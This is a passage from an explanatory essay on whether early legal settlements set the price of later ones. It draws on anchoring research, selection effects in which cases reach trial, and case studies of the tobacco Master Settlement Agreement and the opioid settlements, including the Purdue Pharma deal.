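A follow-up experiment with 391 people suggests that the settlement itself added little. Participants read about a pedestrian injured by a truck, with different endings to the lawsuit. Those who thought the case had settled rated the defendant's responsibility at 4.31, compared with 4.59 among those who thought the pedestrian had only filed the suit and 4.53 among those who thought a jury had found the defendant liable. The differences between these three ratings were not statistically significant. Only those who thought a jury had cleared the defendant gave a clearly lower rating, 3.78. So the accusation seems to make people suspicious, and a settlement doesn't remove the suspicion.

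Companies often deny fault when they settle, but readers hardly noticed the denial. A third of those who read about a settlement without a denial thought it included one. The researchers found few differences between the two versions and combined them for most of their analysis.

Neither study varied the settlement amount, the factor that matters most for a focal price. One respondent complained that without knowing the sum, "the mere fact that they settled provides almost zero information." A judge considering a $600 million settlement of insider-trading claims called it "counterintuitive and incongruous" to pay so much if the defendant had done nothing wrong. People probably infer more guilt from larger payments, but these studies don't test that.

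People can draw these conclusions and still approve of settling. For *Settlementality* (2024), Bregant, Robbennolt and Winship surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 US adults. Most thought at least three-quarters of disputes should end in settlement, and the most common answer was 100%. Respondents also tended to want defendants who settle to admit fault and apologise.

### Would lawyers with money at stake respond in the same way?

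Most of the people in these experiments had nothing to lose by giving a poor answer, and the mock jurors had probably never valued a claim before. A lawyer who has settled hundreds of injury claims can compare a new case with those, and loses money and clients by estimating badly. The judge studies weaken this objection, because the judges were swayed despite their experience. But a judge answering a questionnaire has no opponent to point out that $75,000 is irrelevant.

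Wistrich and Rachlinski (2013), in *How Lawyers' Intuitions Prolong Litigation*, found that experienced lawyers put off or rejected good settlements for bad reasons, such as having already spent a lot on the case. They did not test anchoring, but they cite research in which experienced lawyers valued the same case very differently. This suggests that even experts are uncertain enough for an outside number to influence their valuations.

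Trial lawyers' tactics also provide some evidence. *Requesting Less, Winning More* (Shaw and Larson, 2026) describes American lawyers who drop their clients' claims for medical bills when the bills are small. The judge then rules the bills irrelevant, and the jury sets damages for pain without hearing a low number. These lawyers give up money they could probably have won, so they must think a low anchor would reduce the award by more. Their clients often win large awards, but that doesn't show that the tactic works, since lawyers may use it mainly when they already expect a sympathetic jury.

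Some anchoring effects also replicate poorly. The basic one, in which a number changes people's guesses about a fact, is reliable, and Klein and colleagues (2014) reproduced it in a project with 36 samples of participants. Effects on what people will pay or accept are less certain. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that an arbitrary number changed how much people wanted to be paid for listening to an unpleasant sound, but Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment and found a much weaker effect. Lawyers settling a lawsuit have to guess what a jury would award and then decide what to accept, and the experiments that resemble the first judgement have replicated better.

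Psychologists also disagree about why anchoring happens. A common explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from it. Without an agreed explanation, it is hard to predict which laboratory effects would also occur in negotiations between well-prepared law firms.

### Influence or a common cause

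Even if lawyers respond to numbers as mock jurors do, similar settlements may simply reflect similar claims. *From Meaning to Money*, a paper on how jurors set damages, notes that awards vary but are typically larger for more serious injuries. Amounts can also rise together over time. If an appeal court makes claims easier to win a month after the first settlement, later settlements will be higher, and the first will seem to have caused the increase.

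The trials that researchers can see are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes, and Priest and Klein (1984) explained why. In their model, each side estimates the claim's value with some random error, and they go to trial only when the claimant's estimate is far above the defendant's. Both sides can see when a claim is clearly strong or clearly weak, so they settle it. They disagree about the close cases, so those reach trial, and claimants win about half of them.

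Suppose 100 people have claims, of which 60 are strong, 20 are weak and 20 could go either way. Only the 20 uncertain claims reach trial, and claimants win ten. If a new law weakened the claims, so that 20 were strong and 60 were weak, claimants would still win ten of the 20 trials. Anyone who looked only at verdicts would miss the change in the law. Landeo notes that the 50% result requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. A company that wants to protect itself against later suits has more at stake than the claimant, so it would settle more of the cases it expects to lose, and claimants would win fewer than half of the trials.

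Settlements are a selected sample too, which can make an earlier figure look more influential than it was. Take five claims for $1,000,000, with trial costs of $100,000 a side and chances of winning of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. If each settles midway between the least the claimant would accept and the most the defendant would pay, the amounts run from $200,000 to $600,000 and average $400,000. Now suppose another claimant's $450,000 settlement becomes public, and all five claimants refuse to accept less. The defendant won't pay that much for the two weakest claims, so they go to trial. The other three settle midway between the two sides' new limits, for $475,000, $525,000 and $600,000, an average of about $533,000. Those three would have averaged $500,000 without the earlier figure, so it raised their settlements by only about $33,000 on average. The rest of the $133,000 increase comes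 from the two weakest claims leaving the sample.

The average settlement has risen by $133,000, mostly because the two cheapest claims went to trial instead of settling. The three claims that still settled would have averaged $500,000 without the earlier figure, which raised their average by only about $33,000. A researcher who compared average settlements before and after would overstate the effect on those three claims fourfold and miss the two extra trials.

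To avoid this error, a researcher would need records of every claim, including those that went to trial, those the claimants dropped and those settled in confidence. Insurers hold such records. They also set aside money for each open claim and revise the sum as their view of the claim changes. If those sums jumped in the week an unrelated settlement became public, with no new ruling or evidence to explain it, that would be good evidence of influence.

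Another approach is to look for first settlements whose size had nothing to do with the strength of later claims. A company close to bankruptcy, for example, might settle cheaply because it had no more money. If similar claims against solvent companies then also settled cheaply, while equally strong claims filed under the same law before news of the first settlement did not, the law and the facts could hardly explain the difference.

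The clearest test would be an experiment. Bavli and Mozer's design could work with mediators, the neutral negotiators who help parties reach a deal. A court with a mediation programme could randomly choose which mediators see a list of earlier settlements before proposing a figure, then compare the two groups on settlement amounts, time taken and the number of cases that still go to trial.

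## What did the first tobacco settlements fix for the whole industry?

Tobacco litigation comes close to one of these tests, because the first cigarette company to settle was nearly bankrupt and paid very little, while its larger rivals faced the same claims and could afford far more. Within three years those rivals agreed to pay about $246 billion, which suggests that the first settlement did not set the price. The terms the later deals shared came mostly from a national proposal that never took effect.

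### Four decades of refusing to pay

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, after medical studies linked smoking to lung cancer. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) describes how the companies decided to fight every claim, whatever it cost, through exhaustive questioning, long trials and every possible appeal. Most of the first hundred or so claimants gave up. In terms of the settlement range, the companies raised the claimant's trial costs until the threat to sue was no longer credible. In the 1980s a jury awarded one family $400,000, the industry's first loss, but an appeal court overturned the award and the family ran out of money.

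The states instead sought to recover what they had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A state had not chosen to smoke, so the companies couldn't easily argue that it had accepted the risk. Mississippi sued in May 1994. That same year, Florida passed a law that let the state prove its losses with statistics and barred the companies from arguing that smokers knew the dangers. A paralegal also took more than 4,000 pages of internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The documents indicated that the companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and health.

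The number of lawsuits rose about tenfold in three years. At the end of 1997, each of the five largest companies faced between about 364 and 547 lawsuits, according to *Lawsuits Facing the Cigarette Industry in the United States* (1998) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In *The Tobacco Deal*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) calculated from share prices that the market valued the American tobacco business of RJR Nabisco, the second-largest company, at roughly nothing, although it earned about $1.4 billion a year. Shareholders apparently expected lawsuits to use up all its future profits.

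### Liggett settles first

Liggett, the smallest of the five, had less than 2% of the market and heavy debts. In March 1996 it settled a class action by smokers and the claims of five states, becoming the first cigarette company to agree to pay anything over smoking and health. The five states together got about $5 million over ten years, plus 2.5% of Liggett's pretax income. A year later Liggett settled with 17 more states for 25% of its pretax income over 25 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* reported profits of about $8 million, which would have made these states' share $2 million a year. Liggett also admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and promised to hand over documents and provide witnesses against its rivals.

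These terms did not set the price for the other companies. The industry's pretax profit was about $8 billion a year, and a quarter of that over 25 years would have come to $50 billion, a fifth of what the companies eventually promised. Everyone involved knew that Liggett had little money and that the states had accepted its cooperation in place of cash. Washington's attorney general said openly that the payments would not be substantial but that the deal would strengthen the state's case against the other companies.

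Liggett's settlement raised what people expected the other companies to pay. Dahiya and Yermack found that its rivals lost more than $7 billion in market value in the two days after Liggett's first announcements, while the shares of Liggett's parent company gained $30 million. Investors had learned that the industry's joint refusal to settle was over and that one of its members would now help the claimants. This information pushed later settlements higher, the opposite of what a low anchor would do.

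### Four states and a failed national deal

On 20 June 1997 the four big companies, most of the states suing them and a group of class-action lawyers announced a national settlement worth about $368.5 billion over 25 years. It would have ended the states' suits, banned class actions, capped what individual smokers could collect at $1 billion a year and ruled out punitive damages for past conduct. Only Congress could impose some of these terms, especially on people and companies who had not signed. The Senate turned the proposal into a much harsher bill, the companies campaigned against it, and it failed on 17 June 1998.

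Mississippi's trial was due to start on 7 July 1997, before Congress could act on the proposed national settlement, so the companies settled with the state separately. The *Comprehensive Settlement Agreement and Release* (1997) gave Mississippi 1.7% of the annual payments proposed for all the states. Those payments were set to rise from $4 billion in 1998 to $8 billion from 2003, taking Mississippi's share from $68 million to $136 million. The state's first payment, $170 million, was 1.7% of the $10 billion that the proposal required up front. Both sides expected Congress to pass the national deal, whose terms would then replace most of Mississippi's.

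Florida settled in August 1997, and Texas settled in January 1998 for 7.25% of the same national schedule. Minnesota settled in May 1998, after months of trial but before a verdict. On 23 November 1998, the four companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, for a reported $206 billion over 25 years.

The table converts each deal to dollars per resident, using the 2000 census. The first four totals come from GAO and include lawyers' fees, with the separately agreed fees added for Minnesota. The last total is $206 billion plus the fees that Bulow and Klemperer report, which are $750 million a year for five years and $500 million a year after that. The totals are rough because payments rise with inflation and fall when cigarette sales fall.

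| Settlement | Total over 25 years | Residents | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, July 1997 | $4.0 billion | 2.8 million | $1,400 |
| Florida, August 1997 | $12.9 billion | 16.0 million | $810 |
| Texas, January 1998 | $17.3 billion | 20.9 million | $830 |
| Minnesota, May 1998 | $6.5 billion | 4.9 million | $1,330 |
| 46 states and others, November 1998 | $220 billion | 241 million | $910 |

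Mississippi's settlement per resident poorly predicted what other states would get. At Mississippi's rate of $1,400 per resident, Texas would have received about $29 billion and the November group about $337 billion. Mississippi had 1% of the country's population but got 1.7% of the national schedule, while Texas had 7.4% of the population and got 7.25%. Differences in what smoking cost each state may explain part of the gap, but these figures don't measure those costs.

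The payment schedule carried over from one settlement to another much more than the amount did. Mississippi and Texas used the same annual sums, inflation adjustment and link to sales, but different percentages. Coordination on a formula could produce this match, but the early deals have a simpler explanation. While the national proposal was before Congress, each state could expect its share of that schedule anyway, so neither side had much reason to bargain over anything else.

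### How Minnesota's deal raised the others

The agreements with Mississippi, Florida and Texas all contained most-favoured-nation clauses, which allowed for differences in population and "other appropriate factors". The clauses applied only to later settlements that another state reached before a verdict, so Texas couldn't use its clause to claim Mississippi's higher rate. Minnesota settled after all three states, on terms more generous per resident than Florida's or Texas's, and its settlement triggered all three clauses.

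The 1998 *Stipulation of Amendment to Settlement Agreement and for Entry of Agreed Order* committed the companies to paying Mississippi an extra $550 million between 1999 and 2003. That added about 16% to the roughly $3.4 billion the state would have received over 25 years on the original schedule, before any adjustments. The Texas *Stipulation of Amendment* added $2.275 billion, and Florida's total rose from $11.3 billion to about $13 billion.

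Dividing each state's extra payments by its percentage of the schedule gives a national total of about $32 billion for Mississippi and $31 billion for Texas. These totals are nearly equal, so the clause preserved the original gap between the states, with Texas getting much less per resident.

Because of the clauses, the $6.1 billion the companies promised Minnesota cost them another $2.8 billion in Mississippi and Texas alone. In return for the extra money, the companies got both states to give up any right to a further increase in payments. The states kept only the right to copy certain other terms, such as public health measures or guarantees of payment. When the companies negotiated with the 46 remaining states that autumn, a higher price would no longer have reopened those two deals.

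Some campaigners expected Minnesota's settlement, the highest and best known of the recent ones, to set a minimum for other states, but it didn't. On the day of the settlement, Bill Novelli, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, predicted in *Minnesota Sets New Standard For Tobacco Settlements* (1998) that no state would settle for less. Six months later, 46 states settled for about a third less per resident. Their claims were probably weaker on average. Minnesota had taken its case almost to a verdict, whereas nearly half of the 41 states that sued had filed only after the companies began negotiating, and a few states had not sued at all. The collapse of the Senate bill had also left the states without a national deal to wait for.

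### A payment on every pack

Nearly all the money in these deals comes from annual payments. Each company pays in proportion to its share of the cigarettes sold that year, and the total rises or falls with the number sold. Selling one more pack therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to a company's bill, as a cigarette tax would. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that the November agreement would eventually add about 35 cents a pack, or 40 cents including the four states that settled earlier. The failed national deal would eventually have added 62 cents.

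Because every large company owed the same amount per pack, each could raise its price without losing many customers to the others. They all raised prices after the Mississippi and Florida settlements, and again in the days after the Texas and Minnesota settlements. The payments depended on national sales, so smokers in Kentucky helped pay for the Texas settlement.

Bulow and Klemperer used the 1997 proposal to show how little a charge on each pack could cost the companies. A pack then sold for about $2, so adding the 62-cent charge would raise the price by 31%. Most studies found that a 10% price rise cut cigarette sales by about 4%, so sales would fall by about 12%. Governments would collect about $13 billion a year. If the companies still made 33 cents on each pack, their annual profits of $8 billion would shrink by about $1 billion. If they instead raised prices by 10% more than the charge,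 they would probably earn more than before.

Only $2.4 billion of the November deal, about 1% of the total, was true damages, meaning a fixed sum that a company owes however much it sells. The companies split it according to their market values, without trying to measure how much illness each had caused.

### Companies that had never settled

A charge that applied only to the four big companies would have let new manufacturers undercut them. Cheap cigarettes cost about 20 cents a pack to make, so a new manufacturer that didn't have to pay for a settlement would have had an advantage of 40 cents a pack. The Master Settlement Agreement dealt with this in two ways.

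Smaller companies that joined owed nothing on sales up to 125% of their 1997 level. More than 45 companies eventually signed, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General. State laws based on a model attached to the agreement required manufacturers that stayed out to put about as much per pack as the companies that joined paid into escrow, to cover any future claims against them. Bulow and Klemperer calculated that a 35-cent deposit would require a price rise of about 55 cents, because the deposits weren't tax-deductible. Staying out would then cost 20 cents a pack more than joining. A state that didn't pass the escrow law risked losing its whole settlement payment, and a state whose courts struck the law down could lose up to 65%.

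A company that had never sold a cigarette when the states sued, and had hidden nothing, still had to pay about as much as the defendants. An ordinary settlement could not have bound such a company, so the states bound it through legislation, which the settlement gave them a strong financial reason to pass.

Liggett did unusually well. It argued that its earlier settlements exempted it from the escrow laws, which would have let it undercut its competitors' prices. Philip Morris, the largest company, paid Liggett $150 million to sign and another $150 million for three brands that were probably worth half that. Liggett also got an exemption worth more than $100 million a year. GAO had estimated Liggett's guaranteed payments to the states at about $45 million over 25 years.

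### A tax that protected the companies?

Bulow and Klemperer called the arrangement collusion. The companies would have broken antitrust law if they had agreed among themselves to raise prices by 35 cents, but they did it through a settlement. The states and their lawyers shared the proceeds, and smokers, in whose name many of the suits had been filed, paid for it. The economists feared that other industries would settle lawsuits the same way. Cigarette wholesalers and a Brazilian manufacturer later challenged the arrangement under antitrust law, but federal appeals courts ruled against them in 2001 and 2006. In 2006, Bulow still maintained that the settlement had preserved the companies' profits (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2007).

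The main reply is that higher cigarette prices reduce smoking. By the economists' own estimate of demand, adding 40 cents to the price of a $2 pack would cut sales by about 8%, and they accepted that marketing limits and higher prices would benefit public health. They objected to the method, and would have preferred a settlement with real damages, the same marketing limits and a promise by the companies not to oppose an increase of up to 35 cents in any state's cigarette tax. But they conceded that many states, including North Carolina, would not have joined on those terms. Congress had also just failed to pass a national increase, so the realistic alternative in November 1998 was probably no national price increase.

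Share prices complicate the claim that the companies escaped cheaply. Between August 1995 and September 1999, a dollar invested in Philip Morris grew to $1.71 and a dollar in RJR to $1.28, compared with $2.28 for the American stock market as a whole. Dahiya and Yermack attribute the shortfall to the settlements, but the returns also include the damage done by the lawsuits, which the settlements partly ended. Shareholders may therefore have lost a great deal from being sued and fairly little from settling.

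Sales have since fallen sharply. Florida's official forecast, *Tobacco Settlement Payments to Florida* (Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research), puts the 2025 volume used to calculate its payments at 24% of the starting level. The settlement did not cause all of that decline, because Americans were already smoking less before 1998 and other measures followed. The companies never owed a fixed sum for past harm, so their payments shrink as they sell less. At the minimum inflation increase of 3% a year, a $100 payment in the original schedule would have grown to about $222 after 27 years, but the volume adjustment cuts it to about $56.

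### What the deals left open

The Master Settlement Agreement ended the states' claims but few others. It gave the companies no protection from private claims, which made up most of the lawsuits. Individual smokers and classes of smokers could still sue because the protections in the 1997 proposal had required legislation that Congress did not pass. The federal government sued the industry in 1999.

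The agreement also left the states free to spend the money as they liked. At a 1999 North Dakota legislative hearing, a representative asked whether the money could pay for a dike in Grand Forks. Attorney General Heidi Heitkamp answered that "you can use this money for whatever you want to use it for". New York borrowed against its future payments and put $4.2 billion into its general budget in 2003. Nevada uses part of its share for university scholarships. The later opioid settlements included spending rules partly in reaction to this.

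The payments have no end date. Nevada received $32.7 million for 2026, according to the text of the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces $33.7 Million Payment from Ongoing Settlement* (2026), though the headline gives a slightly higher figure. Many disputes concern the escrow laws. If the settling companies lose market share to manufacturers outside the agreement, they can claim a reduction from any state that has not diligently enforced its law. They withhold the disputed money while arbitrators decide each year separately, which has produced a long backlog. Massachusetts recovered $600 million in 2024 by settling seven years of these disputes at once, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Washington State got $277 million from R.J. Reynolds and others in April 2025, and has since agreed to accept about $66 million from Philip Morris. The Philip Morris deal covers the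 years up to 2015, and arbitration over later years continues, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PM to Pay Washington $66M Under MSA Deal*.

Minnesota has a separate dispute over its own 1998 settlement. In July 2024 its attorney general accused Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds of using a federal corporate tax cut that took effect in 2018 to reduce their payments. The Minnesota Medical Association's *Ellison Continues Pursuing Owed Tobacco Settlement Money* reports that a court has since agreed with the state and ordered the companies to pay in full from then on. The court left the two sides to negotiate how much the companies owed for the earlier years.

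## Did the first opioid settlements predict the later ones?

The opioid cases reversed the tobacco pattern, in which Liggett, the first cigarette company to settle, paid very little and its rivals paid far more. Purdue Pharma, Teva and the three biggest drug distributors each paid their first claimants roughly one and a half to three times as much per resident as they later agreed to pay across the United States. Johnson & Johnson was the exception, though its early figures include a court judgment that it never had to pay.

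Opioids are a class of painkillers that includes OxyContin, which Purdue began selling in 1996. The addiction epidemic began with prescription pills, then moved to heroin and later fentanyl. It has been linked to more than 900,000 American deaths since 1999 (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal sentence*).

### Purdue's guilty plea in 2007

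Purdue's sales staff told doctors, without research to support it, that OxyContin was less addictive than other painkillers. In May 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug. *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding* (2007), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, put the total at $634.5 million. The company forfeited $276.1 million, paid $160 million to government health programmes and set aside $130 million for private claims. Its criminal fine was $500,000, the legal maximum.

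The prosecutor, John Brownlee, told a Senate committee that the company's $600 million share equalled 90% of its profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence (*Testimony of The Honorable John L. Brownlee*, 2007). He predicted that the convictions would be a strong warning to executives elsewhere in the industry. The hearing was titled "Ensuring that death and serious injury are more than a business cost".

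Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* dates the conspiracy from May 2007, the month of the first plea, to at least March 2017. Purdue was therefore breaking the law throughout the five years of compliance measures and independent reviews it had agreed to in 2007. It marketed opioids to more than 100 prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting the drugs to illegal use, and it misled the Drug Enforcement Administration, which limits how much of these drugs a company can make. It also paid two doctors to prescribe more.

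The 2007 payment may still have had some effect, because the later offences were different from the false claims about addiction. Nobody can know what Purdue would have done if it had paid nothing, or ten times as much. But the $600 million was small next to the roughly $10.7 billion the company paid its owners, the Sackler family, from 2008 to 2018, although nearly half of that went on the company's taxes.

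The $600 million figure also did not become the price of later claims. Oklahoma alone, with 1.2% of the country's population, got $270 million from Purdue in 2019. The state was suing over different conduct and a much larger death toll, so there was little reason for the two figures to match.

### Oklahoma and Ohio in 2019

By early 2019 Purdue faced nearly 2,000 lawsuits, mostly from state and local governments. The main claim in the opioid suits was public nuisance, meaning that a defendant has harmed a whole community and must pay to put it right, a remedy courts call abatement. For opioids, abatement means paying for treatment and prevention, so the amount depends on what those programmes would cost each year and how long they would run.

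Oklahoma's case was the first to come to trial. Purdue settled for $270 million in March 2019, two months before the trial began. According to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Attorney General Hunter Announces Historic $270 Million Settlement with Purdue Pharma*, an addiction centre at Oklahoma State University was to get $102.5 million at once, $75 million over five years and $20 million worth of medicine. Cities and counties got $12.5 million, and $60 million covered the cost of the lawsuit. Purdue had already said it might file for bankruptcy, but the state's attorney general, Mike Hunter, described the money as "bankruptcy proof", according to the Associated Press' *Purdue Pharma Reaches $270M Settlement in Oklahoma* (2019).

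Teva, an Israeli maker of generic drugs, settled with Oklahoma for $85 million just before the trial. Johnson & Johnson went to trial alone and lost. In August 2019 the judge ordered it to pay $572 million, the estimated cost of one year of the state's abatement plan. The award later fell to $465 million because of a calculation error, according to Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Sets Aside $465 Million Public Nuisance Opioid Verdict* (2021).

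The $572 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson was far more than Purdue had paid, although Johnson & Johnson's drugs made up less than 1% of the state's opioid prescriptions. Wells Fargo analysts had thought the company might owe more than $2 billion, and shares in opioid companies rose after the ruling, according to KFF Health News' *Judge Rules Johnson & Johnson Must Pay $572M In Opioid Lawsuit*. The ruling could therefore have lowered investors' estimates of opioid liability while raising the estimates of people who had expected a smaller judgment.

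Analysts immediately began to scale up the Oklahoma award to the whole country. Claims Journal (2019) quoted one who thought a national settlement of $50 billion or more was "not unfounded", and another firm's estimate that abatement would cost $37 billion to $49 billion. Multiplying the original award of $144 per Oklahoman by the national population gives a similar figure, about $48 billion.

The next test was a federal bellwether trial of claims by two Ohio counties, Cuyahoga (which includes Cleveland) and Summit (which includes Akron). Four companies settled for $260 million in October 2019, hours before the trial was due to start. According to Summit County's *Summit and Cuyahoga Counties Settle with Drug Maker and Distributors* (2019), the distributors AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson agreed to pay $215 million in cash, and Teva agreed to provide $20 million in cash and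 $25 million worth of addiction medicine. Johnson & Johnson had already settled with the counties for $20.4 million.

Hunter Shkolnik, a lawyer for Cuyahoga, said the counties had "set an important national benchmark for the others", according to PBS's *$260 million deal averts 1st federal trial on opioid crisis*. The same day, four state attorneys general announced a tentative national settlement, which some states refused to sign. Psychiatric News' *Ohio Opioid Settlement May Set Tone for $50 Billion Global Agreement* put the settlement's value at $48 billion, or $145 per resident, almost exactly the rate of the original Oklahoma award. The match may well be chance rather than anchoring, because the Oklahoma award charged one company for one year of programmes, while the proposal covered several companies and thousands of claimants.

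### The national deals

In July 2021 the three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion to settle the claims of states and local governments. The distributors owe $21 billion over 18 years, and Johnson & Johnson owes $5 billion over no more than nine.

Four months later, Johnson & Johnson won its Oklahoma appeal. The state's supreme court held, 5–1, that nuisance law covers "discrete, localized problems, not policy problems", and that the company did not control its drugs after selling them. Miller (2021), in *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson*, notes that a California judge had tentatively sided with the company the week before. The national settlement stayed at $5 billion. Johnson & Johnson's chance of losing had presumably fallen, but the ruling bound only Oklahoma's courts, and about 3,000 suits were pending around the country.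 When the deal became final in 2022, 46 states had joined, all but Oklahoma, Alabama, New Hampshire and Washington.

The pharmacy chains held out longer but lost at trial in 2021, when a federal jury found that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had created a public nuisance in two other Ohio counties, Lake and Trumbull, according to Southwestern Law School's *Opioid Litigation Presentation Outline* (2022). The next year all three chains agreed to national settlements, as did the drugmakers Teva and Allergan. National Opioid Settlements (2024), the official site for these deals, lists the amounts, which include lawyers' fees and earlier settlements with particular states. The amounts are maximums because a company pays more as more local governments join.

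The table divides each sum by the 2020 census population of the area it covered, which was 4.0 million for Oklahoma, 1.8 million for Cuyahoga and Summit counties together, and 331 million for the United States.

| Defendant | Date | Deal | Total | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue and the Sacklers | March 2019 | Oklahoma | $270 million | $68 |
| | May 2026 | National | $7.4 billion | $22 |
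| Teva | May 2019 | Oklahoma | $85 million | $21 |
| | October 2019 | Two Ohio counties | $45 million | $25 |
| | 2022 | National | $4.5 billion | $14 |
| Three distributors | October 2019 | Two Ohio counties | $215 million | $119 |
| | July 2021 | National | $21 billion | $63 |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 2019 | Oklahoma judgment, reversed 2021 | $465 million | $117 |
| | October 2019 | Two Ohio counties | $20.4 million | $11 |
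| | July 2021 | National | $5 billion | $15 |
| Walgreens | 2022 | National | $5.5 billion | $17 |
| CVS | 2022 | National | $4.9 billion | $15 |
| Walmart | 2022 | National | $2.7 billion | $8 |
| Allergan | 2022 | National | $2.0 billion | $6 |

Teva's totals include a drug that reverses overdoses, which the parties valued at $1.2 billion nationally. If every state took the smaller cash alternative instead, Teva's rate would be $11.

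### Why the early prices were higher

The distributors would have owed about $39 billion if they had paid the whole country the same amount per resident as the two Ohio counties. They agreed to pay $21 billion, about half that, and the national deal also ended the states' own claims. The gap is wider when the 18-year payment schedule is taken into account. At 5% interest, 18 equal yearly payments totaling $21 billion are worth about $13.6 billion today, or $41 per resident.

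The best explanation for the counties' higher price is that the distributors wanted to avoid a trial. A verdict for the counties would have raised the price of every other claim. At the later national rate, the two counties would have received about $114 million, so the distributors paid roughly $100 million extra, less than half a percent of their eventual national bill. Che and Yi's model predicts this for a defendant with many cases to come and a good chance of losing the first. The benchmark that Shkolnik announced was a poor one because the counties' price included a payment for avoiding the first federal trial, something no later claimant could offer.

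Opioids may also have hit these counties harder than most. Ohio as a whole got a larger share of the later deals than it would have based on population alone, but that difference is much too small to explain a rate twice as high.

Among the pharmacy settlements, those of Walgreens and CVS do look coordinated. Walgreens pays $5.5 billion over 15 years and CVS pays $4.9 billion over ten. If each pays in equal yearly instalments, both deals have a present value of about $3.8 billion at 5% interest, and their values stay within about 5% of each other at any rate from 3% to 7%. But the companies announced their deals together, so they probably bargained over one figure at the same time, rather than one following a price the other had already paid.

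### What Purdue could pay

Purdue could not have kept settling at any of the rates in the table. At Oklahoma's $68 per resident, a national deal would have cost about $22.6 billion. A congressional committee estimated in 2021 that the Sacklers were worth $11 billion (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers*).

A defendant's wealth limits the settlement price, however strong the claim is. For example, a claimant has a 40% chance of winning $1,000,000, and a trial costs each side $100,000. If the company could pay the full award, she would accept anything above $300,000, and the company would pay up to $500,000. But if the company has only $350,000 left after setting aside its own trial costs, a trial is worth $140,000 to her on average, minus her $100,000 of costs. She would then accept anything above $40,000, and the company would pay at most $240,000.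 These limits would stay the same even if her damages rose to $10 million.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, six months after its deal with Oklahoma. Bankruptcy gathers all the claims against a company so that its creditors share what it has. Most of the lawsuits against Purdue specified no amount, but the amounts in the rest totaled more than $40 trillion. The $7.4 billion plan pays about two cents for every $100 of that. The federal government also agreed to collect only $225 million of the $8.3 billion in penalties it announced in 2020, to leave more for other claimants.

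Oklahoma did well because it settled early, and other states got what remained. Texas expects $286 million from the final plan, or about $10 per resident, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas secures $286M as $7.4B Purdue Pharma opioid settlement takes effect* (2026). California expects about $11 per resident.

The Supreme Court changed the price of the Purdue settlement more than any earlier settlement did. The first plan would have protected Purdue's owners, the Sacklers, from lawsuits, including those of people who had not agreed to it, although only the company was bankrupt. In June 2024 the Court ruled that a company's bankruptcy could not give its owners that protection. The family then had to persuade claimants to give up their suits, and anyone who refuses the money can still sue. NJBIZ's *NJ to get $125M from $7.4B nationwide opioid settlement* puts the new plan $1 billion above the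 earlier one. The Sacklers paid more for a narrower release, presumably because they again faced a real threat of being sued.

It is harder to tell whether the total rose over the whole period. Heisig (2019), in *Four drug companies reach $260 million settlement to avoid first federal opioid trial*, reported that Purdue's offer that year was worth up to $12 billion. The final $7.4 billion is all cash, while the headline values of earlier offers may have included more than cash.

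The plan took effect on 1 May 2026. The Sacklers paid more than $1.5 billion that day and Purdue paid about $900 million, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement* (2026). The family's payments run for 15 years and will total $6.5 billion to $7 billion, around 60% of its estimated wealth in 2021. Lawyers told Judge Madeline Cox Arleo, who sentenced Purdue in April, that the Sacklers needed the time to sell other businesses. "They'd rather pay it from future money than pay it now," Arleo said. A new company, Knoa Pharma, has replaced Purdue, and the states appointed its board.

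This is the only major opioid settlement that pays individual victims, who should get about $8,000 to $16,000 each. Some may get nothing because they can't find prescription records from decades ago.

### What tobacco did shape

The tobacco settlements had little influence on the amounts of the opioid settlements, but they did shape some of the terms. Many states had spent their cigarette money on things unrelated to smoking, and the National Academy for State Health Policy's *Understanding Opioid Settlement Spending Plans Across States* attributes the safeguards on opioid money to that experience. The national deals of 2021 and 2022 require states and local governments to spend at least 85% of what they receive on an agreed list of ways to abate the epidemic. The paper gives the minimum as 70%, which seems to be the part reserved for future programmes. Unless a state arranges otherwise,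 15% goes to the state government, 15% to its cities and counties, and 70% to an abatement fund, on which an advisory committee makes recommendations.

Each opioid company owes a fixed maximum that does not grow with its sales, because the negotiators did not copy tobacco's charge on every pack. Bulow and Klemperer had wanted more of the cigarette payments to be fixed. Since selling another pill adds nothing to what a company owes, the payments don't work as a tax that all the companies can pass on to customers together.

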